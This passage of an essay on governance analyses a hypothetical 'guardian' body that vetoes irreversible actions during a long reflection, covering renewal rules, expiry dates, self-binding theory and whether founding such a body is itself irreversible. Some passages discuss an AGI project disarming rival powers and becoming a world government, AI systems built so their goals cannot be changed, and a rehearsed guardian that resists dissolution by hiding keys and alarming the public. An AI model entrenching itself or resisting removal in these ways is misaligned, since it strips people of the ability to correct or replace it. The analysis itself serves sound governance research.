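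The two processes could look the same to the people inside them, because in each a majority agrees to one more extension for reasons that seem good at the time. A better test is whether refusing gets harder with each vote. The pause can end when it is no longer needed if opponents still have a real chance of winning the tenth vote, but it is likely to become permanent if the chance of refusal halves each time, even if everyone's intentions are good.

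The 2026 notice extending the emergency of September 2001 gave as its reason that "the terrorist threat continues", which an official could write in any year. Renewing a guardian's authority could instead require a public account of what people had learned since the last renewal and what they expected to learn next. If the account stayed the same for three terms, people would have little more to learn by waiting.

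### An interim government for AGI

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an expiry date for a much more powerful body than the guardian. It argues that the first project to build AGI might advance so quickly that it became a world government in practice. This makes it more desirable for the project to operate under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years. People would design better permanent institutions after more thought and with AGI's help. Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim that such an arrangement is best overall.

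It cites Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, as its precedent. Intelsat's members signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the American partner a majority of the votes. The American partner gave up that control under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, later than planned, and capped any one member's share at 40 per cent.

But the United States still needed the other members in 1973, because a telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end. In Forethought's scenario, the project might be able to disarm every other military power before the renegotiation began, and would then need nobody's consent. Forethought would reduce this danger by having several democratic countries run the project with fixed voting shares, so that if one government turned autocratic, the rest would oppose it. That helps only if the countries can still jointly control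 the AGI when the interim period ends.

### Designing the renewal

| Design | What it is meant to prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate lapses unless somebody renews it | Survival through inaction | The holder files the renewal, as American presidents do |
| A body the guardian cannot influence decides | Self-renewal | Its members depend on the guardian's account of the danger |
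| Each renewal needs a larger majority | Renewal out of habit | A minority can end the guardian while it is still needed |
| Each renewal removes some powers | A single choice between everything and nothing | The drafters may remove the wrong powers first |
| The keys stop working on the end date | A guardian that ignores a lost vote | Whoever issues new keys controls the renewal |

The default matters most when renewal is difficult. The whaling pause outlasted its review date because whaling countries needed three-quarters of the votes to end it. In 2019 American senators proposed the opposite default for national emergencies, which would have ended after 30 days unless Congress approved them. A similar bill in 2025 set the limit at 20 working days of each chamber and required Congress to approve every later renewal. The president would then need majorities in both chambers to continue an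 emergency, instead of the third of one chamber needed to sustain a veto.

England's Parliament used expiry dates to control the army. From 1689 it authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time. It nearly always renewed the law, but the need for renewal gave the monarch a strong reason to summon Parliament every year.

Requiring a larger majority at each renewal counteracts escape velocity, because it raises the risk of losing a renewal while the guardian's influence lowers it. Suppose a chamber of 300 needs 151 votes to renew the mandate the first time, then 165, 180 and 195. A guardian with 190 steady supporters would win the first three votes and lose the fourth. The drawback is that the mandate would lapse even if those supporters, nearly two-thirds of the chamber, had good reasons to keep it.

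Each renewal vote is less frightening if the guardian's powers shrink over time. A guardian might begin with a list of seven forbidden acts and lose one at each renewal, so that people could see what happened without that protection. Keys with a built-in end date, like the expiring pause contracts on Ethereum, need no one to enforce the date. But they would do little to limit a guardian whose vetoes depended on friendly governments rather than on keys.

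The American record also suggests some smaller rules. The mandate should name calendar dates for its renewal votes, so that nobody can delay a vote by pausing a countdown. Each renewal should be a separate bill, and legislators elected since the previous vote should decide it.

People also need to know what will replace the guardian. As in the standard model of veto bargaining, legislators who think a lapse would be disastrous will renew almost anything. Section 702 was easier to let lapse because collection could continue until March 2027, and agencies could still seek an individual court order for each target after that. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. The guardian's mandate could provide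 a similar fallback, such as letting ordinary courts freeze the most dangerous projects for a few months after it expires.

### Waiting for the end date

A reliable end date has a drawback, because people who dislike the guardian can wait for it. Critics of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran objected that some limits on its centrifuges ended after about ten years and the cap on its enriched uranium after 15, so Iran could comply until then and lawfully expand its programme afterwards. The United States left the deal in 2018, so nobody knows whether Iran would have done this.

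Suppose a company values an irreversible probe launch at 100 and a recallable version at 60. The guardian will block the first for the rest of its term but allow the second. If the company discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, waiting t years for the irreversible launch is worth

100 / 1.05ᵗ

With 20 years left, waiting is worth 38 to the company, so it builds the recallable version. With five years left, waiting is worth 78, so it waits. The guardian loses its influence over this company about ten years before the guardian's mandate ends. A company with a discount rate of 1 per cent would wait from the start, since even a launch in 20 years is worth 82 to it. People who want to settle the galaxy may well be that patient, and many of them could have probes ready on the day the mandate ends. Goertzel's fixed term of 200 years would postpone this rush but not prevent it.

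An uncertain end date would help with the less patient company. If the mandate had a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, it would last 20 years on average, but waiting would always be worth only 50 to that company, so it would never wait. Waiting would still be worth 83 to the patient company. A random date would also be hard to defend, because the guardian would have a 23 per cent chance of disappearing within its first five years. A renewable mandate creates some of the same uncertainty without a lottery, if the outcome of the vote is really in doubt.

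The mandate could also prevent all the blocked projects from going ahead at the same time when the guardian lapsed. Its vetoes could pass to the legislature for one year, and each would end unless the legislature voted to keep it. A company that had waited 20 years would still have to persuade legislators that its launch was a good idea, which the guardian was never allowed to consider.

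## Whether creating the guardian is itself irreversible

Expiry dates, outside interpreters and shared keys only limit a guardian that already exists. Somebody has to found it first, and the founding may be the kind of act that the guardian is supposed to block. The objection runs as follows:

1. A guardian must be strong enough to stop anyone who attempts an irreversible action.
2. A body that can stop anyone can also stop people from removing it.
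3. If nobody can remove the guardian, founding it is irreversible.
4. The guardian's rule forbids major irreversible actions until the reflection period is over.
5. The rule therefore forbids founding the guardian.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true, so anyone who wants a guardian has to reject at least one of them.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is truer of some actions than others. If 20 organisations could launch self-copying probes and the guardian could stop only 19, the twentieth launch would still spread probes across the galaxy. But a guardian that saved 19 of 20 threatened species would have prevented most of the losses.

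In the second premise, "anyone" could mean each actor separately or all of them together. Suppose the guardian has 30 per cent of the world's military strength and four states have 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. The guardian can defeat any one of them, but the two largest together could remove it or launch probes in defiance of it. If removal depends on force, any coalition strong enough to remove the guardian is strong enough to ignore it, so rejecting the second premise in this way also weakens the first.

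That trade-off disappears if people can remove the guardian in ways that don't help them launch anything, such as withholding its budget or letting its keys expire. Compound's pause guardian, for example, can halt new loans but cannot stop the token holders from replacing it.

Whether the third premise holds depends on who must be able to reverse an action, how quickly, at what cost and how completely, for it to count as reversible. Humanity might be able to dissolve the guardian within a year at little cost and still not restore what it had before, because the guardian's surveillance network could remain. Making the guardian easy to remove is also risky. Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutions meant to protect the far future have to be almost impossible to abolish, because voters would otherwise dismantle them when they became inconvenient. They think this is incompatible with democracy,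 which lets each generation change course. They are criticising a much broader programme than a temporary veto, but the fate of the Israeli and Hungarian offices suggests that the pressure to dismantle such institutions is real.

The fourth premise has a timing problem. The rule doesn't exist until the founders adopt it, so they wouldn't break it by creating the guardian. But the reason for the rule, that people may be badly wrong about what matters, applies to the founders too, and they would be acting before anyone had learned anything from the reflection.

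### Whether reflection can come first

Ord puts safety before reflection. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity can become safe without first making the choices it was supposed to reflect on. He argues that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill suggests that people might enhance their intelligence before they reflect, although whether to do so would be one of the main questions for reflection. Stocker thinks later generations may be able to repair environmental damage, but not to reverse human enhancement or certain political reforms.

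The Effective Altruism Forum's *Long reflection* entry concludes from such criticisms that if nearly every way of reducing existential risk also closes off some options, it may make no sense to divide the future into a stage of safety and a later stage of reflection.

Lasting safety does seem to need arrangements that are hard to undo. A disarmament treaty with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. Raising that to 90 per cent would mean cutting the annual risk to about 0.1 per cent. A treaty that firm would look like lock-in, though the parties could soften this by making it very hard for one state to leave but possible for all of them to end together. Stocker's objection, like Hanson's, is therefore weaker against a plan that allows a few irreversible choices, in this case for safety, and keeps the rest open.

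Stocker thinks the best reply to his objection is that the reflection might be very short. By one estimate, all the human minds in history have performed about 10³⁶ computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. If computation can settle moral questions, people might need a guardian for only a few days. But they could make irreversible mistakes while building the computer.

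He also doubts that those taking part in the reflection could judge its origins fairly. Philosophers whose work depended on a guardian might conclude that founding it had been right, just as Aristotle defended the slavery his society depended on. People could then keep the guardian even though they were free to dissolve it.

### What theories of self-binding add

The usual example of justified self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to argue that people can rationally restrict their own future choices when they expect their judgement to fail. This supports founding a guardian before the temptation to launch becomes too strong. But the ropes were temporary, and the sailors who controlled them could not hear the song because they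 had wax in their ears. By analogy, the people who can dissolve the guardian should not be those who gain most from a launch or from the guardian's survival.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster backed away from treating constitutions as self-binding, because the people who write them often want to bind others. The founders of a guardian would bind their rivals and everyone born later, so they could not defend it as self-control.

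#### Jefferson and Madison

Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after that time.

Jefferson expected the reply that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent", because representation is unequal, factions take over public councils and bribery corrupts them. This supports the third premise. A clause that lets a legislature dissolve the guardian does not make its creation reversible if its supporters can block the vote.

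In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that automatic expiry could leave a country without a government and create factions that would not otherwise exist. He also thought that some burdens, such as debts incurred to repel an invasion, benefit the people who inherit them. A guardian that prevented a catastrophe would be a burden of this kind. Madison's condition was that the living should not owe more than they had received, so the guardian's founders would have to show that it would benefit later generations at least as much as it burdened them.

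He added that people can consent to old laws tacitly, by not objecting. This argument is less convincing if the guardian can punish or silence objectors, but a body that can only block launches has few ways to do either.

#### Ross's puzzle

The Danish jurist Alf Ross found a logical difficulty in rules that govern their own amendment. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets it out as a deduction. Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds vote for any amendment, and the legislature uses this rule to replace it with a three-quarters requirement:

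1. An amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the legislature approve it.
2. Two-thirds approved the new rule.
3. The new rule is therefore valid, so an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters approve it.

The conclusion is supposed to follow from the first line, but it contradicts it. Saying that the two rules apply at different times doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the new rule gets its authority from the old one. Ross's solution was an unwritten rule that nobody can change. As Suber quotes it in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, people must obey the authority the constitution names until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on.

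Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, thinks law can live with the contradiction in self-amendment. He found that 47 American states had amended their amendment rules, and that no court had ever struck down such a change for being paradoxical. He also argues that if every valid law needed the authority of an earlier one, no legal system could ever have begun. The founders of a guardian therefore don't need its rule to authorise the founding. This answers a logical objection, but it doesn't show that founding a guardian is wise.

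Suber also uses a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that would help the mandate's drafters. A legislature with "self-embracing" power can give its power away for good, while one with "continuing" power can do anything except that. The power to dissolve the guardian should be continuing, so that no frightened or bribed legislature could surrender it. The founders would then have to make one rule permanent: that people can always dissolve the guardian.

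#### Unamendable clauses

Some constitutions try to put certain rules beyond amendment. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (da Silva, 2004) discusses Brazil's, which protects the federal state, the vote, the separation of powers and individual rights. Some lawyers think a legislature could get round such a clause with two amendments, one to delete the clause and another to abolish what it protected. Da Silva disagrees, arguing that the legislature received its amending power from the people who made the constitution and so cannot enlarge that power by itself.

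India's Supreme Court has applied a similar argument. Although the Indian constitution lists no unamendable clauses, the court ruled seven to six in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973) that Parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". During Indira Gandhi's state of emergency, Parliament passed an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits. The court struck this down in 1980, reasoning that a body with limited power cannot use that power to remove the limits.

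In 2015 the court also struck down an amendment that would have given the government a share in choosing judges. This supports the second premise, since a body that could block constitutional changes blocked a change to how its own members are chosen. The judges had no army, so a guardian could become hard to reform even if it could not use force. But Parliament has still amended the constitution more than 100 times, because the core that the doctrine protects is fairly small.

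### Founding it in stages

One could answer the self-application argument by rejecting its third premise. The founders could start with a body that only publishes data about dangerous projects. After five years it might gain the power to order 30-day pauses, and after another five the power to issue lasting vetoes. Before each increase in its power, people would check that they could still dissolve it.

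This reduces protection in the early years. If the chance that somebody takes a disastrous irreversible step is 1 per cent each year, the chance of one before the guardian can issue lasting vetoes is almost 10 per cent. Together, the stages can also produce the entrenchment they were meant to prevent. If each of four expansions carries a 5 per cent risk of disabling the exit, the combined risk is about 19 per cent. The founders would need to set a limit on the total risk before the first stage, because each expansion will look small compared with the powers the guardian already has.

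### A veto without force

The minimal design already suggests a second reply, which is to give the guardian a veto but no means of enforcing it. This reply rejects the second premise, because a guardian without soldiers cannot physically resist removal. It also gives up much of the first premise, because the guardian depends on governments to enforce its vetoes, and the most powerful government may be the one that wants to launch.

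In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether a state in that position can make a believable promise. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy their sovereignty, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They aren't sure that AI could ever give one country that much power, but they worry that rivals who feared this outcome might start a war to prevent it.

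Such promises might fail because the country becomes so strong that penalties which look large today no longer matter to it, or because its leaders or their aims change. Spending money to show good intentions proves little, since an aggressive government would also pay to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. In Patell and Guest's model, the threat of a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as what it would gain by breaking its promise. If it values dominance at 1,000 and would lose 50 from a ruined reputation, the threat of that loss would not restrain it.

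One proposal is to raise the penalty for breaking a promise by requiring a deposit. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. States that agreed to enforce a guardian's vetoes could make similar deposits. But a state with overwhelming power might seize its chips back, or be so rich by then that losing them would not matter.

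Promises are more useful while nobody is sure who will win. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 30 per cent chance of being crushed. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI can give one country the power to crush it, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get that power first and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. The combined chance is 51 per cent, so the rival attacks. If an American promise not to do so halves the last figure to 40 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 26 per cent and the rival does not attack. But if the rival were certain of the first two points, the same promise would leave the chance at 40 per cent and the rival would still attack. This is a reason to get governments to accept a guardian early, as with other binding deals that depend on not knowing who will win.

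#### Locks that anyone could use

Patell and Guest also consider making promises impossible to break, instead of only deterring people from breaking them. Developers might build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty or build any successor that lacks the same restrictions. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Patell and Guest warn that if someone learned how, the same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. It would also restrict people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents.

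This warning applies to a guardian. If people invented a lock that permanently guaranteed the guardian's limits, a future dictator could learn from it how to protect a regime the same way. Inventing the lock could be a more serious irreversible step than founding the guardian, because people could not make everyone forget how the lock worked, even after dissolving the guardian.

A more limited device might avoid some of this danger. Patell and Guest note that it is easier to design a weapon that works only in certain places than one that has to identify who attacked first. A guardian's interceptors could be designed to work only above launch sites, so that the guardian could stop a rocket but could not use them to threaten a parliament that had voted to dissolve it. Outsiders would still have to verify that nobody had altered the interceptors or secretly built others.

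### When doing nothing is also irreversible

A third reply is that founding the guardian and not founding it may both be irreversible. If there is no guardian and someone launches self-copying probes next year, humanity loses the chance to reflect first. A rule against irreversible steps cannot forbid both choices, so on this view the fourth premise doesn't settle whether to found the guardian.

If the founders may justify creating the guardian by weighing one irreversible loss against another, it is hard to explain why others may not do the same. A company could argue that each year without a launch puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, which is true because the universe is expanding. The founders could answer that creating the guardian preserves more options than it closes, but this is a judgement about the merits, and the guardian's mandate was written to avoid such judgements.

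### An open exemption

Last, the founders could say openly that the rule does not cover the founding. The mandate would bind everyone from the day it took effect, and the founders would defend adopting it on its merits. They would thus reject the fourth premise as it applies to them. Constitutional theory offers some support, since da Silva's argument depends on distinguishing the power that makes a constitution from the lesser powers the constitution grants, and a rule made by the constitution-making power need not limit that power.

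But it is unclear who holds that power for the whole of humanity. A group of governments or a single company with very advanced AI could claim it. Defending the guardian's creation on its merits also requires people to agree, before the reflection begins, that the guardian is worth the risk.

This is the most honest of the four replies, and it works best combined with founding in stages. The exemption should cover only the first, weakest stage. Otherwise the guardian's supporters could call each expansion another founding and claim the exemption again.

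### Tests for a founding act

The founders could be required to rehearse dissolving the guardian before it issued its first veto. On a date chosen by its critics, its keys would stop working, its staff would lose access to their systems and its pending cases would pass to the courts. Observers would record how long this took, what it cost and what failed. Checking first proved useful when ICANN replaced the internet's master key. It postponed the change, planned for October 2017, by a year after data suggested that some network operators were not ready.

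When the founders rehearse removing the guardian, a separate team should play a guardian that refuses to leave, because a cooperative one would make the rehearsal too easy. This guardian could file lawsuits, hide copies of the keys and warn the public of an imminent catastrophe. The founders should repeat the rehearsal before each increase in the guardian's power, because a procedure that can remove a small office may not be able to remove a body that several armies obey.

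Other tests could expose problems that a rehearsal would miss:

- Lawyers could search for a way round the limits in two steps, such as first changing the rule on amendments and then extending the guardian's term.
- Engineers could list everything that would remain after dissolution, including sensors, weapons and trained AI systems, and show how people would dismantle it.
- The founders could publish their estimates of the risk of founding the guardian and the risk of doing without it, so that others could challenge both.
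- Each founding government could say whether it would accept the same mandate if its worst rival appointed the first members. A government that would refuse is probably relying on the people it expects to appoint, and it cannot choose their successors for ever.
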